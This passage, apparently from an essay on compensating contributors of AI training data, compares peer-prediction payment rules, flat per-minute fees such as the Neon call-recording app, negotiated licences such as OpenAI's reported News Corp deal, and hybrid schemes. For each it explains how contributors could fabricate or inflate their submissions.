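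Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation*, add the cost of collecting data. Their buyers want to estimate an average, such as the mean level of a pollutant. A broker asks the contributor with the lowest costs to take nearly all the measurements and the second cheapest to take just one as a check. Each is paid

cost + share of the profit + d × (expected squared gap − actual squared gap)

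The gap is the difference between the two contributors' averages, and the expected value is calculated as if both were honest. The weight d equals c × N² / σ², where c is the cost of a measurement, N is the number of measurements the contributor has to take, and σ² is the variance of the measurements.

Suppose a contributor has to take 100 measurements at a cost of 1 each. If it takes only 50 and makes up the rest to fit, it saves 50. But an average of 50 measurements is less precise, so the expected squared gap grows by σ² × (1/50 − 1/100). Multiplied by d, this increase costs the contributor an expected 100, twice what it saved.

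The guarantee again depends on the other contributor being honest. The paper proves that no useful payment rule can make honesty the best choice regardless of what others do, because a contributor can invent data for free if nobody else collects any. The two contributors could also agree on the same false average. The proofs assume that the measurements follow a bell curve with a known variance and that the broker knows everyone's costs.

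Even an honest contributor takes a large risk under this rule. With 100 measurements on one side and one on the other, the adjustment averages zero, but about one time in twenty the contributor would lose more than 30,000 on work that cost 100, before counting its share of the profit. If both contributors had equal costs and took 100 measurements each, the corresponding loss would be about 600. Few small contributors could accept either loss, and a broker would need a deposit to collect the money.

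*A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (Clinton, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to text and images. The developer describes each item by a few numbers. To score a contributor, it picks one of these numbers from a random item in the other contributors' data, then uses the contributor's own data to estimate what fraction of the others' items have a lower value for that number. If the estimate is 60% and the true fraction is 70%, the contributor's loss is 0.1² = 0.01, and a larger loss means a smaller reward.

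Honest contributors lose less on average as they submit more data. In tests, contributors who padded their datasets with samples from simple statistical models, image generators or language models lost more than honest ones. The practical version of the rule doesn't rule out a gain from lying, but any gain approaches zero as the amount of data grows.

The researchers assume that all contributors draw their data from the same source. That may be roughly true of hospitals that treat the same disease, but not of a news agency and an archive of court records. The archive's data would look suspicious because it differs from everyone else's, although the same difference makes it valuable to the model. *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) raises a related objection, that payments for agreement may not be fair because they don't value everyone's data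 by the same standard. It also describes a 2024 method that compares each contributor's data with a validation set held by the organiser, but this again requires a secret test.

### Flat fees and negotiated licences

With a flat fee, contributors have no score to inflate. The developer also doesn't need to record which users' questions led to which pages, so users keep more privacy. But as Chen, Shen and Zheng note, if the payment is constant, contributors can submit too little data or false data without losing anything.

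A fixed price per item or per minute encourages people to produce as much as possible as cheaply as possible. In 2025 the app Neon offered people money to record their phone calls and sold the recordings for AI training. It paid $0.15 a minute, or $0.30 if both callers used Neon, up to $30 a day, according to heise online. Unless Neon checked the recordings, two users could call each other, leave their phones next to a radio for 100 minutes, and collect the daily limit of $30 each.

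The daily limit reduces how much the buyer loses to each fake account, but it doesn't improve the recordings. Honest users also gave up privacy. Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* describes how they were selling their private conversations to AI companies.

A negotiated licence for a whole archive avoids much of this problem. The developer can inspect a sample, exclude copies and AI-generated material, and agree on a price before paying. OpenAI's reported deal with News Corp is worth about $50 million a year on average. As long as the payments are fixed, News Corp can't increase them by having bots ask about its articles. It could still supply worse material than it promised, so the buyer needs the right to test the data and cancel the contract.

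Fixed payments also don't change with how useful the material is. A publisher whose articles become essential to a chatbot has to wait for the next negotiation to earn more, while a developer may keep paying for an archive it hardly uses. Both sides are likely to look at usage when they renew the contract, so the publisher has some reason to fake usage before then.

Small contributors rarely get such contracts. If lawyers and data checks cost 5,000 per deal, no developer will negotiate over an archive worth 500. A collective can negotiate for thousands of contributors at once, but it needs a rule to divide the money, and if it divides the money by use, contributors again have a reason to cheat.

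A developer can also combine the two by fixing most of the payment and tying a small part to use. If only a tenth of the pool depended on retrievals, the fakes that earned B 200 would earn it 20, and a penalty of 80 would be enough to deter B. But honest contributors whose work became more popular would also gain only a tenth as much as they would if the whole pool depended on use.
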